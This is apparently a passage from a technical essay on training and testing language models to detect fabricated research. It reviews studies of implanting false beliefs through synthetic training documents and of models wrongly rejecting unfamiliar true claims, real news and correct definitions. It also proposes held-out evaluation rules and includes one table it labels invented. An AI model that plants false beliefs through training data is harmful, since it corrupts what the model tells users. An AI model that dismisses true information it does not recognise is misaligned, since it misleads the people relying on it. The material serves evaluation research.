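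The model usually adopted the false claim in its training documents and used it in related tasks. After training on documents about baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, it applied the wrong temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. Most of the implanted beliefs survived both a warning that the model had just been trained on something false and a four-turn debate with another model that argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, were more fragile. Labelling the documents as false helped only with these claims.

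This is a bad combination for training on fabrication, where the most useful examples are technical and believable. One of the study's successful falsehoods was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, a claim that could easily appear in a set of planted errors. A developer who simply added thousands of fabricated papers to the training text, each marked "fabricated", might produce a model that repeats their contents.

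The matched pairs carry less risk if the developer trains the model only on the answers, excluding the user's text from the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model then isn't trained to produce the false document. Slocum and colleagues found that this exclusion weakened the effect of training on a falsehood even when the answers repeated it, whereas the answers in the pairs would dispute it. Using each invention only a few times should also help, because many passes over a small set of documents instilled believable claims about as well as a large set did.

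The training answers also need care, because an answer that summarises a flawed document and accepts its premise may teach the model to accept false claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents that treated a false statement in the prompt as true. These models then believed such statements more readily than models that had only read them in a prompt, although the trained models still backed down when challenged.

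After training, the developer can test whether the model has learned the fabrications as fact by asking about each one on its own. If the model now defines invented terms that it didn't recognise before, the training has worsened the problem it was meant to solve.

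## Testing whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar fields

A trained model can pass a test for the wrong reason. It might score well on altered cancer papers because it checks the numbers, because it recognises the program that altered the papers, or because it knows what cancer papers usually look like. Only checking the numbers would help it spot fabrication in a soil survey.

### Separating a skill from a shortcut

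To find out what the model learned, the developer can change the field and the program that made the fakes separately. These results are invented:

| Test papers | Fabricated papers flagged | Sound papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training fields, same program | 90% | 5% |
| New fields, same program | 88% | 6% |
| Training fields, new program | 55% | 5% |
| New fields, new program | 52% | 6% |

Changing the field barely affects this model's score, but changing the program that writes the fakes lowers it by 35 percentage points, so the model mostly learned to recognise one program's fakes. A developer who tested only new fields would have concluded that the skill carries over. The detector in *TAB-AUDIT* had a milder form of this weakness, since its ranking score fell from 0.987 to 0.883 when a newer model wrote the fakes.

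A fair test would follow these rules:

1. Hold out whole fields. Keeping back some cardiology papers isn't enough if the model trained on other branches of medicine. The test also needs several new fields, because one may be unusually easy.
2. Hold out the programs that made the training fakes, and include some fakes that people wrote.
3. Include true claims that sound false. Wood frogs, for example, can survive with more than half of the water in their bodies frozen. Each such claim needs a false partner that sounds equally odd.
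4. Include real results newer than the model's training data. The model can't recall these, so it has to judge them in the same way as an invention.
5. Match style and length. If a simple classifier can separate the true items from the false ones using only length and common words, the model could be doing the same.
6. Report false alarms beside detections, with separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar items.

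The test also needs many sound items. Five false alarms in 100 sound items are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and when fabrications are rare, that difference determines whether the model is useful. The developer should separately score fabrications that leave no trace in the text, or the test will reward guessing.

### A model that rejects whatever it doesn't know

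Suppose model A rejects any claim it doesn't recognise, while model B rejects a claim only when it fails a check. The test has 100 fabricated claims, 50 true claims from textbooks and 50 true claims from papers newer than either model's training data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims flagged | 98% | 70% |
| Textbook claims flagged | 2% | 2% |
| New true claims flagged | 90% | 8% |

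Only the new true claims reveal that A flags nearly every unfamiliar claim, whether true or fabricated. On the fabricated claims alone, A looks far better than B, flagging 98% of them against B's 70%. It still looks better when the textbook claims are added, with a likelihood ratio of 49 against 35 for B, because it recognises those claims. Among claims the models haven't seen before, A's ratio is 98/90, or about 1.1, while B's is 70/8, or nearly 9. If 3% of unfamiliar claims are fabricated, a warning from A leaves the probability of fabrication at about 3%, and a warning from B raises it to about 21%.

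Several real models behave much like A. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested whether models could recognise invented or altered references without looking anything up. The main set used genuine papers from 2021 to 2023. A second set had 300 genuine references and 148 false ones from 2024 and 2025, beyond the training data of most of the models. The likelihood ratios here follow from the published rates:

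| Model | Older papers: caught / false alarms | Newer papers: caught / false alarms | Likelihood ratio, older | Likelihood ratio, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% / 10% | 84% / 60% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% / 15% | 94% / 76% | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% / 41% | 96% / 76% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% / 13% | 82% / 12% | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% / 7% | 72% / 7% | 10.4 | 9.8 |

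The first three models flagged nearly everything among the newer papers, so Kim and colleagues call their apparent gains in detection spurious. GPT-5.1 rejected 56% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025.

The two Claude models held steady, but they had the most recent training data, so they may have remembered some of the papers. To check, the team gave each model a title and year and asked for the authors. Opus 4.7 still accepted 84% of the genuine papers whose authors it couldn't name, which suggests that memory wasn't the main reason it held steady. Sonnet 4.6 seemed to rely more on memory.

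Reminding the models that their training data had an end date helped some more than others. GPT-5.1 stopped raising false alarms on new papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of them, and it did the same for 53% of older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of new papers and 9% of older ones. GPT-5.1 still raised false alarms when it could look references up in databases. It tended to flag a reference as soon as a single database had no match, and it wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine references from the older set.

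The study also shows that results from different dates may not be comparable. Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on older papers rose from 7% in May to 15% in September, although the model's name, the prompt and the settings were the same. A developer should therefore run the familiar and unfamiliar items at the same time.

### Real events judged fake

Models have also dismissed real news as invented. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's answer: "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation.

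*Wired* attributed denials of the raid to old training data. But when the Tow Center, a journalism research group, put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. Its developer is unlikely to have retrained it that quickly, so CJR attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. That explanation suggests teaching the model to search before it denies a recent event, rather than giving it more training data.

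Evidence in the prompt doesn't always help. In November 2025, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's new Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles and images, but it still responded that they were fabricated (The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). It accepted the date only when it "saw the year for itself" (BusinessGhana, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*).

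Such doubts can also appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, quotes the reasoning Gemini 3 Pro produced before answering questions about current events. The model treated genuine search results as possible satire or a simulation, but nearly always reached a reasonable answer. A test that grades only final answers would miss this. These are anecdotes about models their developers have since replaced, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often.

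### Correct definitions rejected

Over-rejection doesn't require new information. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested models on a subject that they should know well. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. For some they deleted a phrase, and for others they replaced key words with related but wrong ones. They then asked each model whether the definition was correct:

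| Model | False definitions rejected | Correct definitions rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 62% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 96% | 67% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 90% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 78% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 96% | 84% | 1.1 |

The team had expected models to recognise correct definitions but miss subtle changes. Instead, five of the six models rejected most of the correct definitions. Opus 4.6 caught the fewest false definitions, but its rejections were the strongest evidence that a definition was false.

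Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of each model's wrong rejections. For five models, 86% to 98% of these rested on a misreading or an invented fault, such as a qualifier supposedly missing from the definition. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was the exception. Its criticism was accurate in 62% of cases, but it applied a stricter test of precision than the standard does.

Opus 4.6 leaned towards acceptance. In 62% of the wrong acceptances the team read, it had identified the problem but treated it as acceptable. Subject knowledge could also cause a model to miss an omission. Under the standard's definition, standby parts stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". When the team deleted the quoted words, GPT-5.2 with reasoning supplied them in its own explanation and then accepted the incomplete definition.

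Some of these errors are debatable. Many people would accept the shortened definition of a standby part, so Opus's leniency may sometimes have been sensible. The team used only one prompt, and the published version has a placeholder for the definition but not for the term it defines. If the models didn't see the term, they had good reason to reject many definitions. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but the differences between models given the same prompt still need explaining.

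### How the question changes the error

Asking a model to judge a statement seems to encourage it to reject the statement. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods that caught more false assumptions in questions generally also "corrected" more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer, it rejected 93% of the false ones but also 67% of the true ones. With web search, it still rejected 69% of the true ones. On simpler facts, such as those in an encyclopedia, it rejected only 24% of the true assumptions when it could search.

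The checking step tended to reject whatever it couldn't prove. Wang and colleagues also labelled 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot, and found a false assumption in about 13. At that rate, simply answering the question gave better results overall than any method designed to catch false assumptions.

*RPCBench* (2026) found almost no over-rejection in a different setting. It tested whether 11 models would object, unprompted, to a faulty request for a recommendation. It paired each of its 400 faulty requests with a sound version that was otherwise identical. The models objected to 49% of the faulty requests and 0.55% of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 90.

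One likely reason is that these models were trying to complete a task, which makes them less likely to object. Another is that both requests in a pair came with the same background information, so the model may have found the fault from the prompt rather than from memory. A test of transfer should therefore include both direct requests to check a text and ordinary tasks that include a text, because a model could reject too much in the first case and miss most problems in the second.

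### What counts as unfamiliar

For a model trained on text about nearly every field, "unfamiliar" can mean several things. A claim may be newer than the training data, concern a subject that appears only a few times in it, or combine common terms in a way nobody has written down before. The model may also have learned a field's facts but not its conventions, such as what researchers usually leave out of a paper.

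A developer can measure some of this, though each method has a weakness:

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Compare the claim's date with the end of the training data | Recent material is scarce in training data, so familiarity fades gradually before that date |
| Measure how probable the model finds the key words | Odd phrasing also lowers the probability |
| Ask for related facts, such as a paper's authors | A model may know a finding but not who published it |
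| Ask the model whether it knows the subject | The model may be wrong about what it knows |

Using two or three of these together is safer, particularly if the developer picks items on which they agree.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used word probabilities to confirm that two sets of untrue statements differed in familiarity. Fictional statements came from well-known stories; one placed the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Synthetic statements used newly invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The team put 100 statements of one kind at the start of a prompt, then asked 21 open models about real facts.

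The unfamiliar statements changed the models' judgments more than the fictional ones did. With synthetic cities in the prompt, the typical model stopped accepting just over half of the true city locations it had previously accepted. With fictional cities, it stopped accepting 27%, or 17% when the team used only statements that are true within their stories. The gap was similar for word definitions and smaller for medical statements. The facts that models stopped accepting often involved technical terms or obscure concepts.

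This matters for a model that reads documents, because a page of strange claims could make it doubt things it had right. But the list of nonsense names may have led some models to treat the whole exercise as fiction, rather than to stop believing the facts. The models could answer "neither true nor false", and Dies and colleagues counted that as abandoning the fact. A developer can look for the same effect by asking a model a few questions with settled answers before and after it reads an unfamiliar paper.

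### Which checks should carry over

There is good reason to expect arithmetic and consistency checks to transfer. The GRIM test uses the same division whether the data are about earthworms or headaches, and comparing an abstract with a table works the same way in every field. A model that has really learned these steps should be able to apply them to a soil survey without further training.

The argument against the skill carrying over is that a checker has to know which oddities are normal in each field. A particle physics paper may have 3,000 authors, which would be bizarre for a small drug trial. Studies that scan the whole genome usually require a p-value below 0.00000005, which would look suspiciously small in many psychology papers. Groups that match almost perfectly are a warning sign in a simple randomised trial, but not in one where the researchers paired similar patients beforehand.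 The "hairy ball theorem" sounds made up but is a real result in mathematics.

These arguments mostly concern different errors. If both are right, a model that moves to a new field should still catch arithmetic errors but raise more false alarms, because it mistakes the field's conventions for faults. The untrained reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested fit the first half of this prediction. They caught numerical errors about equally well in astrophysics and machine learning, but did far worse on astrophysics citations. A developer could test the second half by giving the model a one-page guide to the new field's conventions. If false alarms fall, missing knowledge was causing them; otherwise, the model has probably learned a general tendency to reject.

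Published attempts to teach this skill have only partly tested whether it transfers. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) compared four versions of a model on claims that went beyond their evidence. One trained version objected in all 40 trials and named the specific flaw, such as a hidden common cause. It wrongly refused only 3 of 281 valid claims, while another version refused 91% of the valid claims. But only five of the valid claims were of a kind held out from training. The model accepted all five, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate on such claims could be as high as about 45%.

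Guo, Ye and colleagues came closer to a full test in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), though they used instructions instead of training. They described common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear or authority, to GPT-4o-mini and told it that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. The model, playing the part of various American adults, then rated the believability of 240 false and 40 true claims about events newer than its training data. On a scale from 1 to 7, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points, and its ratings of the true claims rose.

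For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the list of strategies helped only with the added reminder. The list alone lowered the model's belief in true claims but not in false ones, shrinking the gap between the two from 0.88 to 0.44 points. Adding the reminder increased the gap to 1.96.

The same briefing had a much smaller effect on 749 people. It produced no significant improvement overall, but it helped somewhat with claims about topics they said they didn't know. It didn't lower their belief in true claims.

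The study matched true and false claims for length, but GPT-4o wrote all the false ones, and the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The briefing could therefore have helped the models learn to notice GPT-4o's style, and only a test with another source of false claims would rule that out. A model that passes such a test will still need new tests later, because known checks work less well against forgers who prepare for them.
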